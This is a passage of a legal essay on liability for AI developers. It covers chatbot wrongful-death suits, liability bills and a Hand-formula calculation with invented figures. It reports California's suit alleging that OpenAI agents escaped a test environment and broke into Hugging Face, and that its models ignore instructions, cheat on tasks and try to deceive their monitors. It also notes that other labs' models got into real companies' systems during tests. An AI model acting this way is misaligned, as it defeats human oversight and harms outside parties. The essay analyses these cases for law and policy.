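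These are all allegations. By August 2026 the case had progressed only to a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A related federal case, concerning Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, had also produced only a procedural ruling. The judge declined to make it wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The plaintiffs in both courts claim both strict liability and negligence. A plaintiff's lawyer has little reason to choose between the two, though scholars may disagree about which suits AI better.

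OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and so cannot be a defective one, in three lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accepted this argument, design-defect claims over chatbots would fail regardless of the evidence about the model, and plaintiffs would have to rely on negligence claims.

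Florida has also sued OpenAI. Fischer (2026), in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reports the state's claim that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. This accusation is about conduct, so it could succeed even if no feasible change to the weights would have reduced the risks, because a company can be honest about a danger it cannot remove.

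### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The lawsuit's two main claims are that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and that its promises about safety are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

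Bonta accuses OpenAI of building models that ignore instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. But the legal fault he alleges is developing and testing such models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). On this theory, however dangerous the weights are, OpenAI is not at fault if the test environment contains the model. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

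OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has run into the same problem, and that OpenAI has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The claim about other labs resembles the argument that a flaw comes with the method. It has some force when applied to the models, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests. It is weaker when applied to containment, because if several labs let test models reach the internet, that may only show that the whole industry was careless.

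No court has ruled on any of this. Public nuisance also lets Bonta sue for the state without showing, as a private plaintiff would have to, that the model was a product or that OpenAI sold it to anyone.

### Purely financial losses

Hugging Face itself would have a harder time suing for the cost of cleaning up, because the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for financial harm without physical injury or property damage. Musser gives two justifications for the rule: it protects companies from unlimited liability to strangers for a momentary oversight, and it leaves parties to a contract to negotiate who pays if the product fails.

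The rule explains why the chatbot suits that have advanced concern deaths. Software developers have faced claims over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that made a truck stall at an intersection. Claims over a model that steers a car into a wall or misses a tumor would fall into the same category. A prompt injection that makes an assistant send a firm's money to a thief causes a purely financial loss, as do most of the other attacks on agents that researchers measure. Courts may never consider the quality of the weights in those cases.

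The rule varies by state. When customers of the retailer Target sued over a data breach, a federal court examined eleven states' versions and found that six did not clearly bar the claims. Even where the rule does not bar a claim, a disclaimer in the contract often does. The European directive forbids such disclaimers for the injuries it covers, but it also mostly excludes purely financial losses.

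Customers sued Intel over a patch that fixed a vulnerability in some of its processors but, they said, slowed the chips by up to half. A court dismissed their negligence claims under the economic loss rule. If a developer retrained a model to resist attacks and it became noticeably worse at ordinary work, a court would probably dismiss customers' negligence claims too. The rule therefore gives developers some freedom to accept the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes, but it also removes much of the pressure to train models that way.

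### Crimes that a developer could foresee

Most vulnerabilities do harm only when somebody exploits them, and American courts hesitate to call a product defective because a criminal misused it. Musser discusses three cases that a developer would cite:

- In *McCarthy v. Olin* (1997), victims of a mass shooting sued the maker of hollow-point bullets, which expand on impact. The court dismissed the design claims because the bullets had done what the maker designed them to do.
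- In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the court held that fertilizer makers had no duty to design against harm from people who substantially altered the product, as the terrorists who made a bomb from it had.
- In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), about the poisoned Tylenol, the court refused to make manufacturers treat criminal tampering "as a cost of doing business".

None of the three cases fits prompt injection well. The bullets worked as their designer intended, but an assistant that obeys a stranger's email does not. The bombers altered the fertilizer and the Tylenol poisoner tampered with the capsules, whereas someone who injects a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and only sends the model the kind of input it was built to read.

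Open weights are closer to the fertilizer, because someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals has altered it substantially. Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between. They leave the weights unchanged, but the developer can argue that the user, a third party, chose to commit the crime.

The opposing line of cases starts from foreseeability. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), the court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant. The landlord had known about a series of assaults in the building's common areas and had stopped employing a doorman. The court's reasons apply well to software. Only the landlord could take precautions, and tenants had partly entrusted their safety to the landlord. The duty depended on what this landlord knew about crimes already happening. A later Louisiana case added a sliding scale, under which a very high risk of crime may require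 guards and a lower risk only cheaper measures.

Developers know a great deal about attacks on their models, because researchers publish them and companies pay people to find them. A developer whose agent is compromised by a published attack, rather than a new one, is in much the same position as the landlord. Musser concludes that negligence suits the aim of preventing hacking better than product liability does, since a court has to ask which attacks the developer should have expected. The weights still matter, because how often they fail against known attacks is the best evidence of whether the developer took the threat seriously.

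Foreseeability can also help a defendant. In one of the Florida State University suits, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But a company that cannot foresee one person's plan may still be able to foresee that some users will plan violence. In 2022, Georgia's highest court let a claim proceed against Snapchat on the theory that a filter displaying a user's speed encouraged dangerous driving. The claim did not depend on Snapchat knowing which driver would crash. Plaintiffs have a similar argument if they can show that a model tends to encourage violent users, but not if it only supplied facts that anyone could look up.

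European law gives developers less scope to avoid liability by blaming a third party. Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The claimant still has to prove the defect, but cannot lose merely because a criminal was involved.

The Hugging Face break-in fits neither line of cases. No outside criminal misused the agents, so OpenAI could not point to one.

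### Three proposals for a test of defect

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Its test for a defective design is close to the usual American one. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the system's design was manifestly unreasonable. The test would cover a model's weights whenever an expert could compare two models, as in the hospital-scan example. Since then, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

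The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group published in July 2026 for states to adopt, goes further. It designates the AI model itself as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. Training an open model to remove its refusals would not count as a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that the release would make this possible. That would take away the best argument that developers of open weights have under the fertilizer case.

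Although the bill makes the model a product, its test of defect is mostly about other things. Courts would apply existing law and consider three groups of factors:

1. Control: whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped what the model was doing.
2. Safety and security protocols: among them, safeguards "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks and prompt injection, protection of the weights from theft, and monitoring after release.
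3. Testing before release: whether it was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence, including attacks by skilled testers.

Only the robustness of the safeguards is partly a property of the weights. The rest concerns the system or the developer's conduct, so the bill would bring much of what scholars like about negligence into a product liability case. To address missing evidence, the bill would also require developers to keep records of tests and incidents for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

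Under its weakest provision, which concerns the state of the art, a model could still be defective if its developer matched the best methods available but fell short of the listed practices. This is sensible for testing and record-keeping, since a whole industry can be negligent. But nobody can build a model that always resists prompt injection, so whether a model was defective in that respect would depend on how courts read "reasonably".

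Mark Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which began in October 2024. His earlier proposal for autonomous vehicles, which judges a design by how the whole fleet performs in tests, is one possible basis for a test of defect. It would suit weights better than the other two proposals because it starts from a failure rate. But the institute's principles do not bind courts, and a fleet's crash rate is easier to define than the failure rate of a chatbot that people use for many kinds of tasks.

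### Numbers for the Hand formula

Most of these American rules eventually lead back to whether a precaution was worth its cost. Take an invented case in which a developer could spend $2 million to make its assistant more resistant to prompt injection, and a breach would do $100 million of harm. Without the measure, the chance of a breach this year is 5 percent. If the measure cuts it to 2 percent, the expected saving is

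(0.05 − 0.02) × $100 million = $3 million

and a developer that declines to spend the $2 million is negligent by Judge Hand's reasoning. If the measure cuts the chance only to 4 percent, it saves $1 million and the developer may leave it out. The dividing line is 3 percent.

So the case could depend on whether the remaining risk is 2 percent or 4 percent, and nobody can measure a model's yearly risk that precisely. Testers can, however, measure the success rate per attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safety measure cuts this rate from 0.05 percent to 0.02 percent, that attempts are independent, and that only the first breach does the $100 million of harm.

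| Attempts in the year | Chance of a breach without the measure | Chance with it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.2% | $0.3 million |
| 100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| 5,000 | 91.8% | 63.2% | $28.6 million |
| 50,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | About $4,500 |

The same improvement to the same weights is not worth $2 million if there are 10 attempts, but is well worth it if there are 5,000. At 50,000 attempts it is nearly worthless, because a breach is practically certain with or without it. If every breach did another $100 million of harm, the improvement would be well worth $2 million at 50,000 attempts too, because it would prevent about 15 breaches.

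Some of these quantities are fairly easy to establish. A developer knows what it spends on computing power and staff, and can test how many more ordinary requests a safer model refuses, though it can only guess what a refused request costs in money. Testers can measure the success rate per attempt, but only for the attacks they try, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt can do far better. The size of the loss depends mainly on what the system can reach, so it is easier to estimate for an assistant with a spending limit than for one with free access to a company's accounts.

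The number of attempts is the hardest to know in advance. A developer that hosts its model can estimate it from logs after release and revise its precautions, but one that has released its weights openly will probably never know it. Courts do not expect precise figures, but they can ask whether the developer tried to obtain them. A developer that never attacked its own model before release has no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and would have trouble arguing that the precaution wasn't worth the money.
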